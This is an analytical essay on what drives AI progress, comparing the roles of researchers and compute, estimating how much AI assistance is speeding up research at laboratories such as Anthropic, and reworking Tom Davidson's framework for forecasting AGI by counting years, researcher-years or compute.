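Comparing laboratories doesn't cleanly separate the effects of researchers and compute, because a good idea seldom stays in one company for long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* asks how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months while using less training compute. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, which saved DeepSeek's researchers many failed experiments. Some of OpenAI's effort was therefore in effect an input to DeepSeek's model, so the case doesn't show that DeepSeek's researchers alone made up for its lack of chips.

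### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Developers sometimes break the upward trend in training compute. Until GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with around 100 times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

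The explanation lies in the two stages of a training run. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach it further skills, which since 2024 have included reasoning step by step. Most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning methods, a developer could use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would have produced an equally good model.

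OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI that would have taken more time and experiments than it could manage while competitors were catching up. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute, but a model trained with better methods could still beat it.

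The largest training runs grew 5x a year in the two and a half years after GPT-4, or about 56-fold in total. But most of the best-performing models from that period, like GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The record ECI score still rose faster after April 2024 than before. This is good evidence against the pure compute view, in which progress follows the size of the largest training run.

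GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't show that researchers replaced compute, because OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was rising, from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025. Part of that paid for the experiments behind the new methods. With GPT-5, we can therefore separate training compute from experiment compute, but experiment compute, staff and time remain as hard to tell apart as before. OpenAI also chose the smaller run because it had found a better training method, so in this case progress determined how much compute the run used.

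The break could only be brief, because developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, by one Epoch AI estimate. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and further growth would then mean larger training runs again.

### Experiments that could settle it

An ideal experiment would randomly assign each of many similar research problems to get extra researchers, extra compute, both or neither. It would run for years and then withdraw the extra resources, because a rise followed by a fall would separate the effect of cumulative effort from the effect of time. Nobody could run this on the whole field, but a laboratory could run a small version on its own teams, as Cunningham and colleagues propose.

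The table shows what several simple views predict for a team that normally produces 100 units of research a year.

| View | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only time matters | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only researchers matter | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Only compute matters | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Each partly replaces the other (σ = 1, equal weights) | 141 | 141 | 200 |
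| Each is useless without more of the other | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The last column is needed because a laboratory that doubled only one input at a time and saw no gain could not tell whether its teams needed more of both or whether extra resources made no difference. The figure of 200 assumes no parallelisation penalty. If the larger teams partly duplicated each other's work, all the gains would be smaller.

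The experiment would need many researchers because research output is uneven. Suppose the standard deviation of output across teams equals the average, which seems plausible when a few ideas matter far more than the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in average output from 100 to 141, a laboratory would need about 93 teams in each of the four groups. With five researchers in a normal team and ten in a doubled one, that is about 2,800 people. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of frontier companies in the thousands, so the experiment could occupy most of a company's researchers. Teams would also have to keep their results from one another, or ideas from the well-supplied teams would help the others and hide the difference between them.

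Using AI systems in place of the extra staff would be much cheaper, but they may not be a good substitute. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human labour fell much less. Researchers who ran the experiment with agents could therefore conclude that extra labour soon stops helping, when extra people would have kept helping. METR's result comes from a single run on one task, so the size of this error is unknown.

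Ho and Whitfill propose randomising only compute, giving researchers different amounts and comparing how many advances each makes. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. They concede that testing at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

The cheapest option is to survey research managers. The three questions that Cunningham and colleagues suggest match the three columns of the table, so the answers could in principle distinguish all five views. But managers have rarely seen one input double while the other stayed fixed, and they may exaggerate the value of whatever they are trying to get more of. A laboratory could check their judgement by asking them to predict the effect of a planned reallocation of staff or chips, then comparing their predictions with what happened.

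## What happened when research effort jumped after 2022?

AI systems have improved faster since 2022, but the hiring boom probably explains only a small part of the speed-up. Doubling the growth rate of research staff should have raised the yearly gain in capability by about a sixth within three years, whereas the measured gain nearly doubled.

The years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are still the best available test, because research effort at the leading laboratories began growing faster. If effort matters, progress should have sped up in response.

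### What the law of motion predicts

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can itself rise or fall, and Tadepalli derives from the law of motion how quickly it does so:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

As before, g_A and g_R are the growth rates of efficiency and research effort.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and effort has long grown 0.40 log points a year, or about 1.5x. The two terms cancel when efficiency grows 0.48 log points a year, since 0.6 × 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.48 are both 0.24. Efficiency then improves about 1.6x every year.

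If effort starts growing 0.85 log points a year, about as fast as OpenAI's staff has grown since 2022, the first term rises to 0.51 while the second is still 0.24. Efficiency growth then speeds up, which raises the second term until the two balance again, with efficiency growing 1.02 log points a year.

| Years after the jump | Efficiency growth if effort matters | The same, as a yearly multiple | Efficiency growth if only time matters |
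|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 1.6x | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.8x | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.1x | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.3x | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 2.6x | 0.48 |
| Eventually | 1.02 | 2.8x | 0.48 |

After three years, the field has 3.9 times the effort it would have had on the old trend, but efficiency is growing only 1.7 times as fast. In total, efficiency has risen 7.3-fold, compared with 4.2-fold if it depended only on time.

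The speed of the response depends on λ even when r stays the same. Efficiency growth would reach 0.94 after three years with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, but only 0.67 with a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25. So even a perfect measurement of efficiency three years after the jump would not be enough to determine r.

The starting rate of 0.40 is an assumption, since nobody has a good record of laboratory staff before 2022. It lies between the growth in NeurIPS attendance from 2012 to 2017 (0.31) and the growth in computer-vision authors implied by Erdil and colleagues' estimate (0.64). The test also works only if the laboratories' staff are the right people to count, because the wider AI sector may have had no jump.

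### Can the measurements detect the difference?

Measurements of efficiency can't show whether the jump in research effort sped up progress. In the most recent estimate that Tadepalli uses, the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance fell by 1.17 log points a year from April 2024 to November 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.43 to 1.91. That interval contains the rate predicted if only time matters (0.48) and the rates predicted if effort matters, both three years after the jump (0.82) and eventually (1.02).

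The best estimate of efficiency growth from before the jump is 0.99, for the compute needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. Taken at face value, this and the recent estimate suggest that efficiency growth rose by 18%, compared with about 70% in the worked example. The comparison is very rough, because the earlier estimate is for training models and the recent one is for running finished models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.48 to 0.82, researchers would need estimates from before and after the jump, each about five times as precise as the recent one.

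The ECI gives a clearer record, but converting efficiency into ECI points takes one more step. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, and they assume that a log point of efficiency adds just as much. If training compute grows 1.5 log points a year (4.5x), the worked example implies:

- before the jump, 6.5 × (1.5 + 0.48), or 12.9 points a year
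- three years after it, 6.5 × (1.5 + 0.82), or 15.1 points a year

The predicted speed-up is small because most of the yearly gain comes from compute, which kept growing at about the same rate. Growth in the record ECI score actually rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Extra effort would have added about one point a year by then, only 17 months after ChatGPT's release.

But growth in compute alone should have produced a rate of almost 10 points, more than the old rate of 8. Either the early ECI data are poor, as Epoch AI warns, or the figure of 6.5 is too high. A lower figure would make the predicted contribution of extra staff even smaller. At these values, the research-effort hypothesis can't explain all of the speed-up in the ECI record, and the record is too noisy to show whether effort contributed the predicted two points a year.

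### Reasoning models and the compute they use

Reasoning models are a better explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its long chain of steps ends in a correct answer. One estimate cited earlier is that this improved performance as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run. That is an increase of 2.3 log points in compute, or about 15 ECI points. Spread over two years, it would add 7.5 points a year, about the difference between the old pace and the new one.

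A one-time gain like this should run out. The ECI has risen in a straight line for the two years since the first reasoning model, which is some evidence against a one-time gain. But developers began by using very little compute for reinforcement learning, then increased it much faster than compute for the rest of training, so they may have spread the gain over several generations of models. If so, progress should slow once they can no longer do that.

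Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Records of training compute leave out this inference compute, but the two are partly interchangeable. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. Similarly, a model that thinks for longer can match one that had far more training. Some of the gain since 2024 therefore came from more compute, even though training compute did not grow any faster.

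Supporters of the research-effort hypothesis can reply that people had to invent reasoning models, and that staff hired after ChatGPT may have helped. With only one such invention, nobody can tell whether a smaller workforce would have made it in 2024, a few years later or not at all. The timing fits the hypothesis, but the method would have produced the same sudden improvement if a team of three, like the one that built AlexNet, had found it.

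### AI systems as extra researchers

Headcounts don't include the research that AI systems now do, and most of the evidence on how much they do comes from what companies report about themselves. The think tank CSET warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster research went, because AI systems can write longer programs than a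 person would, and researchers spend much of their time on work other than coding.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover those other things. Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% no longer took any staff time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic didn't publish the list of tasks or their scores.

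The best independent evidence comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. (A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to check.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and uses the company's own logs instead of asking people how productive they felt.

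Developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers first used AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. With the strictest controls for calendar month, the gain was 1.5x, and at most a fifth of the increase came from people working more days.

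This is good evidence that AI increases the amount of code people produce, though the size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, since the company put no limit on AI spending and encouraged everyone to experiment. The gain was almost entirely in newer code. Earlier studies disagree with each other. Controlled experiments found that developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but a 2025 trial found that experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower.

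Each reviewer also handled twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by that step's share of the total time. If writing code takes 40% of a project and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

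### Did Anthropic's progress double?

Anthropic's estimates of the resulting speed-up rose quickly during 2026. The system card (technical report) published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, but according to thezvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for the later Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, a little below METR's estimate of 1.9.

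METR's figure depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different methods of analysis, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily to the tests in its internal index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests this as a possible explanation for the model's large jump in April 2026.

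The same analysis suggests that Mythos Preview improved so much simply because it was a larger model, in which case the jump might be temporary. Todd also thought an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it. METR later saw Anthropic's compute data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

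On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without help from AI. The 80% is much weaker evidence than the finding about compute, because METR calls it a guess and the public can't see most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

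Anthropic's staff gave far larger estimates. In informal polls in October 2026, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

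Even if the staff were right, overall progress would speed up much less than twelvefold. People are only one input to research, with perhaps a third of the weight, and better algorithms supply only part of the gain in capability. In the worked example, three years after the jump, algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.82 log points a year and training compute by 1.5, so efficiency accounts for about 35% of progress. The table shows how much faster capability would improve if AI made every researcher more productive while compute grew as before, both without a parallelisation penalty (λ = 1) and with the worked example's penalty (λ = 0.6).

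| Each researcher's productivity | Overall progress, λ = 1 | Overall progress, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 12x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 56x | 2.0x | 1.4x |

A twelvefold gain would therefore speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. That is below METR's central estimate of 1.9 but overlaps its range of 1.3 to 3.

Experts disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. In April, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of roughly 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast.

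In the calculation behind the table, a fivefold gain is enough only if people have about 83% of the weight in research. That is close to the 80% that Douglas and Verstyuk took from the US research industry, but far above the roughly one-third that laboratory budgets suggest. So this is partly the same disagreement about whether chips or people limit research.

### Naam's objection

Naam doubts that AI is close to speeding itself up without limit. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each increase in capability is worth less than the last, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money.

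Naam wrote in September 2026. OpenAI's own figures, which run to October, show that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, to 46%. This weakens the claim that AI is stuck on short tasks, but the agents still failed more than half the time, which supports his broader point that people remain essential. His prediction of diminishing returns is also well supported by the general evidence on research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

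### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues quantify when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

If a one-point ECI gain from a new model raises research effort by less than about 15%, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1, because they take both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so another full point requires about 15% more efficiency (15 × 0.065 is roughly 1), and therefore about 15% more effort.

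Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. This estimate falls short of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think that even the 9% is probably too high, because it relies on staff's estimates of their own productivity. They also point out that labour is only one input to research. If labour has a third of the weight, quadrupling staff productivity raises research effort by only about 1.6x, or 3% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, which is the low end of Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

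The threshold is also uncertain, because it falls as r rises. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and the 9% estimate would be just above it. If r is 0.8, the threshold would be about 19%.

The productivity gain per ECI point may also be rising. Reported productivity at Anthropic tripled between April and October 2026, from 4x to 12x. If the company's models gained 7 to 14 ECI points in that time, productivity rose by 8% to 17% per point, before adjusting for the limited weight of labour. These figures come from two informal surveys, which are very poor evidence for a trend. However, Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think that gains from newer systems are probably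 approaching the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, without surveys. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a measure of how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of the same model. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, a laboratory would need to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory has published this figure, though OpenAI's use of coding agents is growing very fast.

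## What do forecasts of AGI say when they count years, researcher-years or compute?

Counting calendar years of failed effort gives about a 3% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036. Counting researcher-years gives about 5%, and counting compute gives up to 12%. All three figures come from the same framework and starting assumption. They differ because the number of researchers and the size of training runs have grown fast. If the number of researchers stopped growing and training runs grew only as fast as chips improved, all three counts would give roughly 3%.

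Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy introduced a framework for forecasting AGI using only the inputs to AI research, the fact that AGI has not arrived, and a guess, based on other technologies, about how hard AGI would be to build.

### Laplace's rule and its repair

The starting point is a question the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had also seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

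Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule of succession treats each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed trial. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. After the 64 failures up to 2020, the estimated chance for 2021 is 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the chance of at least one success is 16/81, or about 20%.

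Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule implies that the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year probability is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

His repair is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, f, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. The chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is then

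m / (m + n + 1/f − 1)

The term 1/f − 1 is the number of trials that gives a 50% chance of success, as judged before the first trial. For Laplace's rule it is 1. Davidson's central choice for yearly trials is f = 1/300, so the term is 299 years and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(16 + 64 + 299) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, n rises to 70 and m falls to 10, so the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator is the same because both windows end in 2036. The forecast drops mainly because the window shrinks from sixteen years to ten. Six more years without AGI lower the chance for any single year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

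The formula also depends on what Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula uses one virtual success, so a hundred failures cut an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200. With half a virtual success they would cut it to 1/300, and with ten only to 1/110. Davidson favours values between a half and one. When f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 differs little across that range, from 3.6% with a half to 4.2% with one.

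### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson bases f on four groups of comparable cases. The group he trusts most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the bias of listing only successes, he judges that such a field might have a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, which corresponds to an f of about 1/300. An optimist who gave even odds of success within 50 years would choose about 1/50.

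The next two groups set upper limits. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a chance of success well above 1/100 a year, such technologies would arrive far more often than seems credible. History contains perhaps two developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests an f below 1/130. The last group is famous mathematical conjectures, and about 1 in 170 of them are solved each year. He considers this group the least relevant, although it has the best data.

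He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The choice matters more than any other in the framework:

| First-trial probability | Even odds after | AGI by 2036, judged from 2020 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
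| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The failures since 1956 aren't enough by themselves to produce a very low forecast. Even Laplace's rule, which lowers the forecast most after failures, gives a 12% chance of AGI in the coming decade. A very low forecast therefore requires having believed, before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

### Counting researcher-years

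In the second version of the framework, a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. This forecast uses the doubling reading of "proportionate", since every doubling of cumulative effort contains the same number of trials. If cumulative effort grows by the same percentage every year, the number of trials per year stays constant, and it rises if growth speeds up.

To choose an f for the new kind of trial, Davidson assumes that an ordinary field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, a year contains 4.2 trials, so 299 years equal about 1,265 trials.

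AI grew faster than that. He assumes 11% growth a year, which gives 10.5 trials a year. That makes 671 failures by 2020 and another 168 trials by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 168/(168 + 671 + 1,265), or 8%.

The figure rises from 4% to 8% only because AI research grew faster than an ordinary field. If it had grown at the ordinary 4.3% a year, the two counts would have given the same figure. If the normal rate were 8.6%, about as fast as the fastest-growing single fields in his data, the researcher-year figure would be 5.1%.

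The 11% growth rate is the average for peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. Davidson found no direct count of researchers over time, and his other sources disagree widely. Attendance at the largest conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, while OECD data show AI publications growing only 3% a year over their last ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an unpublished article that Davidson cites, estimated growth in researchers at 3% to 12%. Growth rates from 3% to 21% give a chance of AGI by 2036 of 3.2% to 11%, so this uncertainty matters less than the uncertainty about f.

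Davidson also considered making every researcher-year a separate trial, with no diminishing returns. This treats effort as the headcount reading does. A field growing 11% a year does 1.8 times as much work in the next ten years as in its whole past. The chance of AGI within those ten years could therefore be as high as 65%, if the initial f was large enough not to affect the result. Even after a thousand years of failure by an ever-growing field, the chance of AGI in the next year would be just as high. Davidson rejects this version, partly for that reason and partly because it requires φ to equal exactly 1 in Jones's equation. I think he is right, since the measured returns to AI research are also finite.

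### Counting compute

The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but the largest run was easier to measure and forecast.

To carry f over, he needs an exchange rate between researchers and compute. He notes that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years, growing at 11%, doubled about once. One doubling of researcher-years should therefore have the same chance of producing AGI as about five doublings of compute. This exchange rate is the returns to research effort, r, with effort measured across the whole field. If r were 1, so that each doubling of compute counted for more, his forecasts below would rise from 7% to 13% and from 13% to 22%.

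The 299 ordinary years contain 18 doublings of researcher-years, which correspond to 91 doublings of compute, or 27.3 factors of ten. Davidson starts counting from the amount of computing that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 factors of ten and GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, so compute for the largest run had grown by 17.7 factors of ten without producing AGI.

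He assumed that chips would become another 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would cost 100 million dollars in his conservative case and 100 billion in his aggressive case. The conservative case adds 3.3 tenfold increases in compute, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.3/(3.3 + 17.7 + 27.3), or 7%. The aggressive case adds 6.3, for which the same formula gives 12%, while his own table lists 13%.

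The average of those two is about 10%. Davidson reaches the 15% he reports for compute by averaging this first method with three forecasts based on biology. One uses an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, and another uses an estimate that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. The third gives each tenfold increase between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP the same probability. Two of the three start counting only at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly two weeks of a brain's activity, because he reasons that a smaller run could not have produced AGI. They therefore ignore nearly all the earlier failures, which raises the average.

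| Count | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These are his 2020 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. In the central column, counting compute instead of years raises the chance from 4% to about 10%. Another five points, which make the increase almost fourfold, depend on whether the brain is a useful guide to how much compute AGI needs.

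He weights the three counts equally, assumes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gets an overall 8% chance of AGI by 2036. According to Epoch AI, the combined forecast reaches 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

### The assumptions and what happened next

Davidson's compute paths run to 2036. In the conservative one, a training run costs 22 times as much as GPT-3's and uses chips that provide 100 times as much compute per dollar, which gives 2,200 times GPT-3's compute.

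| | Cost of the largest run | Training compute | Tenfold increases since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, 2036 | $100 million | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 |
| Central, 2036 | $1 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.3 |
| Aggressive, 2036 | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6.3 |
| Grok 4, released in 2025 | | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 |

By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI covered in five years almost all the ground that the conservative path covers in sixteen. The main reason was that companies spent far more than Davidson's conservative case assumed. Matching Grok 4 for 100 million dollars would have required computing to become 77 times cheaper since GPT-3. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, computing became only about six times cheaper. Davidson considered his case conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018.

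The framework gave AGI about a 7% chance of arriving as compute grew to the level used for Grok 4. AGI did not arrive, which is unsurprising at those odds. This lowers a compute-based forecast only slightly, from a 2.2% to a 2.0% chance that AGI arrives during the next tenfold increase in compute.

The second matters much more. On the conservative path, compute grows only 30% from Grok 4 to 2036, which gives about a 0.2% chance of AGI by then. The central path leaves 1.1 tenfold increases in compute, or a 2.3% chance, and the aggressive path leaves 3.1, or 6%. The rapid growth since 2020 made trials happen earlier. It makes AGI by 2036 more likely than Davidson thought only if compute goes on to exceed the level he expected for that year.

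Researcher-years changed less. Most measures of the field's growth since 2020 exceed the 11% a year that Davidson assumed: submissions to NeurIPS grew 18% a year, and research and engineering staff across the sector grew 23%. But new researchers add to a large stock of past work. If headcount has grown 23% a year since 2020, cumulative effort by the end of 2026 is 2.3 times its 2020 level, compared with 1.9 times on Davidson's assumption, so failures accumulate only slightly faster. If the 23% growth lasted until 2036, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 would be 8.5%, compared with 5% at Davidson's rate.

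A forecast that counts calendar years needs updating only because six more years have passed without AGI. The largest expansion in the field's history would not have changed a forecast made this way in 2020. That is a weakness of the method if you believe the expansion sped up progress, and a strength if you don't.

### How failure shifts the weights

A forecaster who is unsure whether to count years, researcher-years or compute can give each a weight and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. Davidson shows that anyone who wants consistent probabilities must adjust them this way. His example is a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Someone who starts out thinking these equally likely and hears nothing in three presses should then think it more likely that the button never makes a sound.

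In the same way, a count that implies earlier AGI loses weight with each trial that passes without AGI. Before the first trial, a count's probability of no AGI within n trials is (1/f − 1)/(n + 1/f − 1). For trials up to 2020, this is 299/363, or 82%, for calendar years, 65% for researcher-years and 61% for compute. If all three counts started with a weight of one third, their weights are now about 40%, 31% and 29%. Extending the compute count to the end of 2026 lowers its weight by about one more percentage point.

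The shift is larger for bolder versions. Davidson paired each alternative with the calendar-year count, with both starting at 50%. By 2020, a compute count with an exchange rate of 1 instead of 5 had fallen to 23%, and a researcher-year count with 21% growth had fallen to 38%. The same researcher-year count fell only to 48% if it started in 2000, because only twenty years of failure then counted against it. For the same reason, the hypothesis that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 23% against the calendar-year count and to 50% against the boldest compute count.

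These updates are small compared with the disagreement about what drives progress. They are also based only on the fact that AGI has not arrived, and leave out evidence that systems improved faster after 2024 or that a larger training run reliably produces a better model. A forecaster who wanted the weights to depend on whether researchers or compute drive progress would have to set them by judgement before starting.

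Failure to reach AGI can also raise the estimated chance of success at the next step. This happens if there is an 80% chance that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, spread equally across the tenfold steps, and a 20% chance that it needs more. Under these assumptions, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute is enough for AGI was 4.4% after GPT-3 and is 5.2% after Grok 4, because fewer steps remain. In Davidson's main framework, failure lowers the chance because there is no end point like 10⁴¹ FLOP.

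### What the framework leaves out

Each trial either produces AGI or counts as a failure, so the year in which METR's time horizon rose from one hour to five counts against AGI as much as 1957 does. This seems wrong, and Davidson accepts that a realistic process would have stages.

He tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. Holding the chance of success within the first century fixed, he found that his 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The rise is this small only if we don't know how many achievements remain. If three independent ones were still missing after 64 years of effort, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036, and all three together 0.8%. Evidence about partial progress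 could therefore move the forecast a long way in either direction, and the framework can't be used to determine which.

In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. He suggested that readers who could rule out AGI for the next five years should also assume failure up to 2025, which cut his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI. But AI improved rapidly during them, and the framework ignores that evidence too, so it is much less clear than in 2021 that the omission makes the forecast too high.

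A different objection to the first-trial probability is that it is arbitrary. Nobody can say what the first trial of AGI research was or how likely it was to succeed, and two sensible people can choose values that differ by a factor of thirty. Davidson replies that any forecast contains such a judgement and that his framework at least makes it explicit. That is a fair defence of the method, but the number is still arbitrary. Epoch AI likewise finds that the conclusions depend very heavily on which comparable cases are chosen. An average such as 8% also hides Davidson's uncertainty, since his own inputs give results from 1% to 18%.

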